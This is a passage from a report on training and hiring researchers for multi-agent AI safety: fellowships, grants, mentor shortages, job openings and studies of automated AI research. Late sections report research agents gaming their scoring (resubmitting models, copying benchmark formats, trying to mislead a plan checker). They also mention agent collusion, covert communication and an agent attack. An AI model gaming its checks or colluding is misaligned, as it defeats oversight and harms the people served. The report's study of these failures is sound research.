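There is a decent case for the new terms, since one $40,000 stipend would cover five fellows' annual budgets of $7,600, and students at well-funded universities may need computing resources and contact with other researchers more than help with living costs. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight*, 2025 fellow Niklas Lauffer called the community the best part of the fellowship and said that mentors can be hard to find in such a small subfield. But $7,600 a year cannot support a doctoral student whose university has no stipend to offer, so the fellowship can only change what already-funded students work on.

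Lauffer is also one of the few fellows whose later career is known. He finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2026 and took a job at Google DeepMind, where he plans to work on the safety of AI agents. Chandler Smith, another 2025 fellow, was a research engineer at the foundation when it chose him. According to his Foresight Institute profile, he is now a doctoral student at Oxford and a student researcher at Google DeepMind. Both are good results for the field, but both men were already doing multi-agent research when they applied, so the fellowship may have made little difference to what they did next.

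### Grants that pay for posts

The Cooperative AI Foundation has also helped start research groups that take students. It gave Conitzer $500,000 from 2021 to set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon. It gave £166,370 to a new group under Jakob Foerster at Oxford, which used the money to hire its first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. Conitzer, Foerster and Schroeder de Witt have since supervised at least seven of the 30 doctoral fellows. I find this the most encouraging evidence in the foundation's record, because a new group can keep taking students after the grant ends, though all three might well have found students without the foundation.

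The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (June 2026) offers up to $10 million for research on the risks from large numbers of agents with different owners. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation, and ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British government funder. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports the call. By comparison, the foundation's new grants for the whole of 2024 came to £657,000, according to Tilli.

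The call has four research areas:

- **Sandboxes and testbeds** are realistic simulated settings, such as online marketplaces, in which researchers can study agents and repeat one another's experiments.
- **The science of agent networks** asks how abilities and failures emerge in groups, and how to detect dangerous ones.
- **Agent infrastructure** means the protocols by which agents prove who they are, build a reputation and make commitments. Researchers would try to break them.
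- **Oversight and control** covers ways to monitor groups of agents already in use and limit the harm they do.

Applicants could request up to $300,000 for exploratory work or up to $1 million for more ambitious work, over one or two years. If every grant were for one of these maximum amounts, the money would fund 10 to 33 projects. Applications closed in August, and the funders expected to announce the winners in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation had not announced any on its blog by October.

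Under the full terms in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, grants can pay for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, but they suit postdocs better. Two years of funding is shorter than almost any doctorate, and a professor who used a grant to take on a doctoral student would still need to find the rest of the money elsewhere. Schmidt Sciences also normally pays in one-year instalments without promising the next, though it can pay several years of a postdoc's salary in advance where a university's rules require it.

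None of the criteria for choosing projects concerns training. One criterion is whether the team has the right expertise and enough time, which is reasonable but favours people already in the field. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the $10 million would pay for about 67 years of work, or 33 people for two years. That is more people than the field's present core, so the call will have to draw in people from elsewhere or buy more time from those already in the field. Which of these happens will greatly affect the field's size, so it would be useful if the funders published how many people the projects employed and what those people had done before.

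The call and the doctoral fellowship also share a gap, because both favour agents with different owners or objectives. The foundation tells fellowship applicants that work on agents that all share a goal is much less likely to get a high score for impact. The sepsis experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues studied that kind of team. The funders expect market forces to solve some multi-agent problems, and a company has a reason to fix its own team of agents. But it may have little reason to publish what it learns or to train outsiders to check it.

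ARIA also has its own programme, Scaling Trust, based on the thesis that agents need infrastructure for making binding agreements securely, in large numbers and without a go-between. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes the programme's aim as new forms of "cyber-physical" coordination, in which agents act on machines and places as well as on data. Such work would mainly need security specialists and people who know mechanism design, and the foundation's introductory course alone is unlikely to produce either group.

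### The academic community

Computer scientists had studied multi-agent systems for decades before the foundation existed, and they have their own training programs. The main conference, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), holds a doctoral consortium where students present their research and get advice from senior researchers. The European Agent Systems Summer School offers short courses taught by academics. Like the textbooks, both teach subjects such as negotiation, auctions and learning in games, and neither is mainly about safety.

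The foundation's schools and the academic community share many people. Kate Larson, a former general chair of AAMAS, taught at the foundation's 2025 summer school. Nisarg Shah, who won the academic community's dissertation award in 2016, taught at the 2026 one. Schroeder de Witt has developed a course at Oxford that his biography for the 2025 school calls the first doctoral-level course on the frontiers of cooperative AI. It might be cheaper to add a few days on safety to an existing academic school than to start another separate one, since the students there already know the game theory. I have seen no evidence that anyone has tried this and measured the result.

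### Where the route narrows

The Cape Town programme has the lowest acceptance rate, at 1 per cent, compared with just under 6 per cent for the 2026 doctoral fellowship. This comparison is misleading because the two programmes attract different applicants and have different requirements. Applicants to the doctoral fellowship must already have a doctoral place or a plan to get one.

Few people can live on the money these programmes provide. The course and the summer school do not pay participants. The Cape Town fellowship supported ten people for three months. The 2026 doctoral fellowship offered living costs to two or three people for up to three years, but the 2027 fellowship will not cover living costs. Support is therefore scarcest for people moving from a short period of supervised research to several years of paid work. The foundation has been expanding the programmes that lead up to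 this transition while withdrawing support for the transition itself. Newcomers now depend on ordinary university stipends, professors with grants, or general AI safety fellowships such as MATS, where the foundation has also paid for a few places.

It is hard to say how much talent is lost there, because nobody has published the relevant figures: how many people finish the course and then apply for something else, how many qualified applicants could not get a place, and how many former participants still work on multi-agent risk after two or three years. The foundation already collects applications for all its own programmes, so it could work out the first figure by comparing lists of names.

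The Cape Town fellowship shows that there is demand for this training outside the usual research hubs. The Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University, which held a workshop with AI Safety South Africa during the fellowship, notes that much AI safety research is concentrated in a few institutions in the United States and Europe. The organisers chose Cape Town partly because it costs less than the British and American hubs and partly because some researchers cannot easily get visas for those countries. Ten people from eight countries did research there with well-known mentors.

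But the fellowship relocated trainees more than expertise. None of the eight mentors named by the foundation works at an African institution. The next step is doctoral study, and of the 21 fellows in the first two doctoral cohorts who described themselves as current doctoral students at a named university, 20 were at American or British universities. The other, Claude Formanek, was at Cape Town and became a research manager on the fellowship. A fellow from Sudan who wanted to continue would probably face the same visa problem a few months later, and the 2027 terms would not help with rent at a university closer to home.

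Another fully funded fellowship, run by PIBBSS, will take place in Cape Town for three months from November 2026 to February 2027, although it covers AI safety in general and not only multi-agent risk. For someone who has already completed a short fellowship, a doctoral stipend at an African university would do more than a second one. Three years at the foundation's old ceiling of $40,000 a year would cost $120,000, about as much as six places in Cape Town.

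## General AI safety fellowships as a way into the work

A newcomer who cannot get one of the few places devoted to multi-agent AI can still apply to a general AI safety fellowship, which pays people to do a research project under a mentor for a few months. The best known is MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. It ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22 and has trained more than 630 researchers, according to MATS (2026).

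### From application to job

MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the program's largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Applicants first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research or policy. Those who pass the first stage then apply to specific streams, each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda.

In *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* (2026), a mathematics and computer science graduate describes applying successfully for a place in autumn 2026. The first form took about two hours. The applicant then took a coding test, which involved writing checks on a language model's output, and a test of research judgement, which involved proposing hypotheses and follow-up work for a fictional AI problem. After that, the applicant wrote about 4,500 words for nine streams and gave a short presentation in a 25-minute interview with OpenAI's safety team. The whole process took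 35 to 40 hours. Eight of the nine streams rejected the applicant, but the ninth made an offer even though the applicant's résumé showed no machine-learning experience.

*How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's application records, gives the numbers for summer 2026.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
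| Reached review by the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Language models did much of the early sorting, screening out applicants who clearly fell short and then scoring the rest on research skills, technical ability and soft skills. *Stream–applicant matching* (2026), from the same set of analyses, reports that only 40 of the 108 people who accepted an offer joined their first-choice stream, so matching was less orderly than the table suggests.

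Fellows usually settle on a project in the first weeks. In one large shared stream, researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research (a nonprofit) pitch projects, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before they state their preferences. After that, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with strategy and obstacles. Fellows write a research plan halfway through the fellowship and present their results at a symposium at the end.

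Ten or twelve weeks is a short time to produce a paper, so MATS offers funded extensions of 6 to 12 months. In recent cohorts it has accepted about 80 per cent of the fellows who applied for one. MATS reports that 75 per cent of the 36 people in the spring 2024 extension published something, counting blog posts and code as well as papers. Within five months, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety, including 33 per cent who were doing independent research, which often means living on short grants rather than having a job.

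### What the companies offer

Anthropic and OpenAI run their own, longer fellowships. The table takes the latest MATS terms from MATS (2026), details of the Anthropic programme from Business Today, and details of the OpenAI programme from Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026).

| | MATS, winter 2027 | Anthropic, late 2026 | OpenAI, 2026–27 |
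|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 4 months | Nearly 5 months |
| Pay | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $3,850 a week in the United States | Monthly stipend, amount not announced |
| Computing | Up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks | About $15,000 a month | Credits for OpenAI's models and other support, amount not announced |
| Output | Research plan and symposium talk; many fellows publish later | Over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers or other public work | A paper, benchmark, dataset or similar |

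An Anthropic fellow's pay and computing cost about $127,000 over the four months, excluding the mentor's time. The same money would fund six places on the Cape Town fellowship. Much of the difference is spending on computing, which matters a great deal for retraining models but very little for repeating a pricing experiment.

OpenAI's fellows will not have access to the company's internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open models and publicly available interfaces. Fellows in either programme can still build a group of agents and study it, as Srinivasan and colleagues did for *Aligning AI Teams*, which came out of the Anthropic fellowship. But neither programme seems designed for observing how thousands of customers' agents behave towards one another.

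### The size of the system

Several other programmes require less of participants. BlueDot runs introductory online courses, ARENA teaches machine-learning engineering for safety research, and SPAR pairs people with mentors for part-time, remote projects. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) arranges the programmes in a grid, with MATS and the two company fellowships at the top, ARENA and SPAR one level down, and BlueDot below them, next to the Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course. The grid's creator admits that the placements are partly guesswork, and one commenter objected to placing SPAR on the same level as ERA, a full-time paid fellowship.

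Zurek (2026) says in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of writing about hiring in the field, that research fellowships will together produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 and that many accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. She gives no source for the total, and the acceptance rates come from her own research, which was unpublished when the review appeared and does not seem to have been published since. She also acknowledges that she had worked in AI safety for only four months.

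The total is surprisingly large, about twice the 1,100 full-time equivalents that the 2025 count by organisation found in the whole field. MATS (2026) has moved to three cohorts a year, but even if all three were as large as the summer cohort, they would supply only 360 people. Most of the graduates must therefore come from programmes with less published information about their results. Some people also appear more than once. For example, a fellow listed in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* had already completed MATS and another technical fellowship.

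MATS is among the most prestigious programmes and made offers to 5.7 per cent of applicants, so an acceptance rate below 3 per cent does not prove that a programme is better or harder to enter. People apply to several programmes at once, which lowers every programme's rate even though the total number of people applying stays the same. The graduate who got into MATS had already failed to get into the OpenAI fellowship and another called Astra.

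Luck probably plays a large part in admission. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), the overview of the unsigned analyses, reports that scores on an older coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. The test may still be useful, because only successful applicants receive ratings, and a test can screen out weak programmers without distinguishing among good ones. But application features explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Zurek also found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, so some rejected applicants could probably have done the work.

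### How many fellows study groups of agents

Nobody seems to have published a count of the multi-agent projects in recent MATS, SPAR or Anthropic cohorts. A very partial count is possible for MATS by reading stream descriptions and asking whether the main subject is interaction among agents. For summer 2026, the answer is no for all seven of the following:

- Neel Nanda's stream on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model)
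- Arthur Conmy's stream on testing interpretability methods
- a stream on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agency and trust
- a stream on AI control, which tries to keep untrusted models from doing harm
- a stream on benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity
- the Alignment Research Center's stream on explaining neural networks mathematically
- the large shared stream, which covers many kinds of single-model research

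The absence of a multi-agent stream among these seven is weak evidence that such streams are rare. If one stream in ten were about multi-agent questions, seven chosen at random would include none almost half the time, and these seven are not a random sample. The shared stream also offers dozens of projects, a few of which could involve several agents. Still, none of MATS's seven tracks has multi-agent risk as its subject. A game theorist might expect to fit into the theory track, but MATS lists its topics as agent foundations, trust and agency, interpretability theory and AI welfare.

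Some general programmes include multi-agent work. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports a track on it within the PIBBSS fellowship, and one of ERA's summer 2026 fellows studied how committees of language models reach decisions. MATS has also announced a residency of 6 to 24 months and lists the safety of multi-agent systems among the problems that need sustained work. The residency would help people who have finished a short fellowship and need longer support.

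The number of people who gain experience in multi-agent research this way depends heavily on the share of fellowships spent on it. At 4 per cent, roughly the share of technical research that is multi-agent, 80 to 100 people a year would finish a multi-agent project, about four times the number of people now at the field's core. At 1 per cent, only 20 to 25 would, and some of them would move on to other subjects.

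The share of fellows who work on multi-agent risk depends largely on which mentors a programme chooses. For its winter 2024–25 cohort, MATS expected to have 80 places, but 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows. MATS chose among the mentors using expert opinions of their research directions. A multi-agent researcher who wants to mentor therefore has to persuade people who mostly work on something else, unless a funder pays for the places, as the Cooperative AI Foundation has done.

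### Do fellows stay?

MATS reports that 80 per cent of alumni who finished before 2025 are working on AI safety or security. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) gives a similar figure for the first four programmes, with 78 per cent of respondents working on alignment or control, or doing alignment research independently. But only 72 people responded, 46 per cent of those eligible, so about 56 of roughly 157 alumni were known to be in the field. The true share would be 36 per cent if everyone who did not reply had left the field, and 90 per cent if they had all stayed. It is probably somewhat below 78 per cent, since people who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

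Retention is probably lower at other fellowships. MATS can choose from thousands of applicants, many of whom already want to work in AI safety, and its name impresses employers. Zurek mentions another estimate, also around 80 per cent, that covers several fellowships, but its author doubted its reliability. She thinks the average could well be lower, particularly for programmes that are short, remote or admit less committed people. Such programmes might still do more good per person, because a fellowship can change an undecided person's plans more than a committed person's.

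A fellowship's retention rate does not measure how much difference the fellowship made. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows stay in the field, but 70 of them would have entered it anyway. The fellowship has then added 10 researchers, despite a retention rate of 80 per cent. Strict selection makes this problem worse, because the people who look best on an application are often those most likely to succeed without help.

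The graduate who joined MATS for autumn 2026 chose it over a master's degree in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon because it offered a quicker way into AI safety. If that person would otherwise have entered the field two years later, the fellowship added two years of work to it, which is useful but much less than a whole career.

In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 respondents credited the program with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from a mentor, according to the unsigned analysis *Where do MATS alumni go?* (2026). Better skills can increase the amount of good research. The other three benefits partly help one candidate get a job ahead of another. If the employer would have filled the post anyway, the field may gain a slightly better researcher but not an extra one. The survey was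 voluntary, and the analysis treats its results as an upper bound on what MATS achieves.

Economists can reasonably estimate the effect of admission by comparing people who barely got in with people who barely missed out, because the two groups are otherwise similar. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) makes this comparison for all 35 public universities in Texas, using cut-offs in test scores. The typical student who barely got in became 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree and eventually earned 8 per cent more.

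No study of this kind seems to exist for an AI safety fellowship. MATS would be a good place for one, since it made 126 offers in summer 2026 and put another 63 people on a waiting list. It could check how many in each group were doing safety research three years later. The comparison would still overstate the fellowship's effect a little, because the waitlisted people ranked lower to begin with. MATS would also need to combine several cohorts, because with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more about one time in eight even if the fellowship had no effect. The score that decided who reached the streams would not work for this comparison, although it looks more like the Texas cut-offs, because people just above that line almost never got an offer either.

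### Too many researchers and too few managers

Zurek argues that the system trains far more researchers than managers, operations staff and people who run training programmes. Vacancies for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Many people learn about the field and prove their commitment to it through a research fellowship, so someone who would be an excellent manager but only an average researcher may never get that chance. Research managers are particularly scarce, and Zurek points out that a good one need not be a great researcher.

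The programmes have begun to respond. MATS's *Autumn 2026* introduced a track for people who want to found organisations or build up the field, though its first fellows started only in late September. Training researchers first may also make sense, since scientists may learn to manage people more easily than managers learn to recognise a badly designed experiment. One of Zurek's readers raised a different objection, arguing that environmental, labour and health movements employ tens of thousands of experienced organisers, so AI safety groups may not be looking in the right places.

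I think the criticism is largely right about the people who keep programmes running, but less so about research managers. A multi-agent group can hire an accountant from anywhere, and an experienced organiser could learn enough about the field to run a fellowship. But a research manager has to notice that a negative profit-gain index does not mean competition, and research training is a sensible way to prepare for that. Fellowships could cheaply add management practice, for example by having former fellows help manage the next cohort's projects.

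### Recruiting for the companies that create the risk

The company fellowships are clearly open to the other criticism, that safety training supplies staff to the businesses whose products are dangerous. Between 25 and 50 per cent of fellows in earlier Anthropic cohorts reportedly received job offers, and according to an unofficial copy of Anthropic's announcement, more than 40 per cent of the first cohort joined the company full-time. MATS is independent, but a commenter on its winter 2023–24 retrospective worried that its choice of mentors and fellows had created a culture that "disproportionately wants to join scaling labs", meaning companies that build ever larger models. The commenter contrasted MATS with ERA, which planned to have two-thirds of its fellows work on governance or technical governance.

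Defenders can reply that someone has to make the companies' systems safer, and that employees are best placed to do it. Most Anthropic fellows publish their work, so outsiders benefit even when the company hires the author. Few MATS alumni seem to have gone straight into making models more powerful. MATS listed three in its 2024 survey report, two of whom worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model.

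How reassuring the 80 per cent figure is depends on what safety staff do for a company. Hiring them is a success if they mainly prevent harm. But if their work also makes products easier to sell, or makes a reckless company look responsible, an alumnus on a safety team may be adding to the risk while still counting towards that figure. Retention figures cannot distinguish between these cases because they count every safety job equally.

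The case for keeping some people outside the AI companies is stronger for multi-agent risk. A company can study its own agents better than anyone else can, but when they interact with a competitor's agents, it sees only its own side. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, researchers at METR were among those who investigated. MATS lists METR among its alumni's employers, along with Redwood Research, the UK's AI security institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It gives one total of more than 200 people for all of these and several other employers, so the total doesn't show how many went to the three companies.

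## Mentors, permanent posts and the effect of AI that does research

Fellowships turn out more beginners every year, but each beginner needs an experienced researcher to supervise the work and, afterwards, an employer. A researcher who gives half a day a week to each of four trainees has three days left for their own research and other work. Multi-agent safety has perhaps 20–25 full-time equivalents at its core, so most of a hundred extra trainees would have no specialist to supervise them. Those who found one would then compete for very few jobs.

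### Why employers turn beginners away

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They came from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies, and most worked on technical safety. They said there were plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. More money does not quickly fix that shortage, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before quality suffers.

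Employers respond by hiring people who need almost no supervision. They put most weight on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they trust. Ordinary academic references count for little, because professors praise all their students. Even a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can work independently or merely does well under close supervision. Some organisations therefore wanted longer trials, while others wanted trials of only four weeks, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. A few large organisations could supervise more people but were constrained by internal limits on headcount.

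More than ten hiring managers gave similar answers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. They wanted people who could lead work from the start and who cared about AI risk, partly because small organisations cannot match technology companies' salaries. BlueDot explains little about how it chose the managers, and ends by recommending its own 30-hour course as a first step. Completing the course may well show motivation, but it cannot give applicants the track record the managers asked for.

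These accounts agree, but they are less independent than they look. Zurek's review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, relies on both of them for its claim that senior researchers are scarce. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, guided Teichman's report, gave Zurek feedback, and is the main source for a widely read article on the shortage of research managers. All the interviews with employers share another weakness. Employers see only the people they hire, so they cannot know how a rejected beginner would have done with a year of ordinary supervision.

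Experienced outsiders apparently find the field hard to enter, even though senior people are scarce. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience called moving into the field the most complicated career change they had ever made. Multi-agent safety may have an advantage, since many economists and computer scientists already supervise doctoral students in game theory or multi-agent learning. Persuading one of them to take up safety questions would add a mentor straight away, whereas a new doctoral student would take years to become one.

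### The shortage of research managers

A research manager can take over part of the supervision, but few people want the job. In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), Kidd calls research management a substantial bottleneck. Managers need management experience, good interpersonal skills and some familiarity with safety research. People who care about AI safety usually want to do the research themselves. Kidd thinks project managers and executive coaches can do the job very well.

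That is more plausible for planning, deadlines and career advice than for scientific review, but different people can do the two tasks. If a manager took over half the supervision of the four trainees in the earlier example, their mentor would get back a day a week, or could take on four more trainees in the same two days. Nobody seems to have measured how much time managers save.

The cost is small, about $1,800 per fellow in Cape Town. The obstacle is finding people. The Cape Town fellowship made a sensible choice in Claude Formanek, a doctoral fellow in the field, because he could judge both the science and the timetable.

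### Vacancies for a multi-agent specialist

At least five recent vacancies had multi-agent work as a main subject. Three were at Oxford, one was at Google DeepMind and one was at Anthropic. The true number is higher, because employers advertise in many places and fill some posts without advertising.

Christian Schroeder de Witt's laboratory at the University of Oxford advertised two posts in February 2026. The holder of the first, *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in AI + Security* (2026), will attack groups of agents to expose covert communication, collusion and other failures that are hard to detect. The holder of the second, *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in AI + Security (Early Career Fellowship)* (2026), will work out mathematically which security guarantees are possible when agents interact. Both posts pay £39,424 to £47,779 a year. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy pays for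 the first until the end of 2027, and Schmidt Sciences pays for the second for 24 months. Either could be extended. Jakob Foerster advertised a third Oxford post, *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in Machine Learning* (2026), which covers multi-agent learning and coordination between people and AI.

Schroeder de Witt was a postdoc in Foerster's group, so the Cooperative AI Foundation's grant to that group eventually gave the field another mentor.

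The company posts are for more experienced people. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Multi Agent Learning, DeepMind* (2026) required at least five years in software development. The listed duties are building learning algorithms and simulations, and none is specific to safety. A job board's copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Agents* also lists a senior research scientist post called "Multi-Agent", at $500,000 to $850,000 a year. Even the bottom of that range is roughly eight times the top of the Oxford scale. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Anthropic wanted a senior scientist and Oxford wanted people who had just finished a doctorate. Even so, universities will struggle to keep the good multi-agent researchers they train.

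Other company posts include some multi-agent work. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, API & Power-Users* post covers coordination among agents along with coding and computer use, and Anthropic has a team that works on coordination as part of making Claude a more effective agent. Such work might prevent miscoordination, but it could also make collusion easier, since agents that coordinate well can also coordinate against customers.

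Charities offer fewer research posts. The Cooperative AI Foundation mostly funds research elsewhere, and two vacancies there in 2026 were for a chief executive and an *Administration Associate* (2026), who would help run the doctoral fellowship. Another charity, the Future of Life Institute, advertised for a *Research Engineer* (undated) to build platforms for alignment research, including environments that shape how agents behave together.

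Of the five main vacancies, only Schroeder de Witt's two are clearly about multi-agent safety, and both are temporary. Two posts are very few compared with the 240 people who applied for the Cooperative AI Foundation's doctoral fellowships this year, even if many of them would not want or qualify for a postdoc. The foundation's new funding call should create some more posts, but few will be permanent because the grants are short.

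### When supervisors leave universities

Doctoral students need a supervisor at a university, so when a professor moves to a company, the field loses training capacity as well as a public researcher. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left universities between 2004 and 2018. Students at the universities they left later founded fewer AI companies and raised less money for them, and the most likely explanation is that those students had learned less about AI. Gofman and Jin did not study doctoral supervision, and their data end before language models became a large business, so their result is only indirect evidence about doctoral training today.

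Nobody seems to have counted how many multi-agent researchers leave universities. Niklas Lauffer's move to Google DeepMind is an example of the usual move from academia to industry, though he may do more for safety there than he could have done at a university. Losing even one established supervisor would noticeably affect the field, because a student who lost Conitzer, Foerster or Schroeder de Witt would have few other potential supervisors.

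Researchers who join companies can still mentor. Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that their safety team at Google DeepMind encourages staff to advise outside projects, and that many of the people it has advised or employed now work full-time in safety. Company researchers also mentor fellows at MATS and in Cape Town. This works well for a three-month project, but a doctoral student needs a mentor for years, and an employee's freedom to advise depends on the employer.

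Postdocs cannot fill the gap alone. Schroeder de Witt's postdocs will help supervise students, but a contract that ends in December 2027 is much shorter than a doctorate that starts this autumn. A permanent post would therefore help the field more than two temporary posts of the same total length, because its holder could supervise several students from start to finish.

### Research with a score to improve

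AI systems might make the shortage of supervisors matter less by doing the research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say one reason to try this is that they have far more promising research directions than researchers. Their AI agents outperformed human researchers on one well-specified problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

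In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the idea on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Chen did the work in the Anthropic fellowship. For each problem, four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly chose a method, wrote a short paper on it, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings on a forum.

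The scoring resembles the profit-gain index. For each benchmark, the score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes, and the overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 40 per cent of one gap and 10 per cent of the other would score 20 per cent, and a method that made no progress on one would score zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

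On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas on seven of the problems. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the people received $150.

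This doesn't show that the agents were better researchers, because they learned from each result and tried again, while the people submitted one idea and never saw how it did. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours them because some methods score well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and read the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

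In a second, more convincing comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and 30 from directions that the agents chose themselves, and found similar results. An experienced researcher's opening idea seems to have added little for this kind of problem, so it would be unwise to train many people mainly to think of ways to improve an existing score.

The agents needed supervision because they sometimes cheated, which Chen and colleagues caught in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the program that checked their plans. None of these attempts ended up among the methods the study reported, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

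All ten problems concern the behaviour of one model. Most multi-agent risks have no established score for automated researchers to improve, and existing scores can mislead. For example, an automated researcher told to reduce the profit-gain index of a group of pricing agents could achieve an excellent score by teaching them to drive customers away, as Lee's GPT agents did. Someone who understands the market has to choose a better target before the search begins.

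Automated research may also create work for the field. In Chen and colleagues' study, the researchers were a group of AI agents that read and built on one another's results. In a test on sycophancy, the score fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent when the agents had no shared forum, but each version was run only once, so the difference could be chance. If laboratories come to rely on such groups, they will need people who know how groups of agents go wrong.

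### Research without a score

AI agents did much worse at open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took its questions from two then unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so an agent could not find the answers online. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data that differs from what is expected.

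Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent six days on each question, with $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and full access to the web. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model Chen and colleagues used. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

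The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. This surprised the project's own experts. Before the test, nine of the eleven who made a prediction expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The people who ran the test stepped in only to patch a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

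Most of the failures were errors of judgement. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents abandoned their more ambitious ideas after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked, then presented the weak negative results as findings. They also spent less than half of their budget for using the model. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims when they should have changed the research.

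Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were involved in the project, any of which could have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

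Since both studies used the same model, the difference between the tasks probably explains most of the difference in results. In Chen's experiment, an agent could find out within an hour or so whether an idea had worked. In Kirgis's, the agent had to work out for itself which experiment would settle the question and when to give up. Much of multi-agent safety research is still like Kirgis's task. An agent can run another version of Lee's market, but people still have to decide whether high prices without punishment count as collusion.

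### What automation does to hiring

The employers Teichman interviewed for MATS say AI is already changing whom they want to hire. Senior engineers get more out of AI tools than juniors because they notice and correct badly designed code, which juniors often accept and someone later has to rewrite. Technical employers still prefer people who can run experiments quickly on an established line of research. They expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors for such work, and more people who can choose a good question, check an AI system's results and direct several systems at once.

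When a reader asked whether the predictions in the 2024 predecessor to Teichman's report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked, though he thought the main types of researcher it described were still recognisable. His interviews are good evidence of what employers expect, but weaker evidence of what they will do. Hiring has already begun to change, however. Farquhar and Shah's team at Google DeepMind allows AI coding agents in all of its engineering interviews, and the two expect that most candidates who choose not to use them will fail.

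Researchers have usually learned judgement by running other people's experiments and having a mentor tell them what they missed. If AI takes over the experiments, employers will have less reason to pay for that apprenticeship just when they most want the people it trains. Training programmes could keep part of it, for example by having a student direct an agent through a study and then find the mistake in the study's conclusions before a mentor reveals it.

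### Doctorates and the forecasts

Someone who applies for a doctorate this winter will probably start in autumn 2027. A British doctorate usually takes three or four years, and an American one often takes five or six, so the student would finish between 2030 and 2033.

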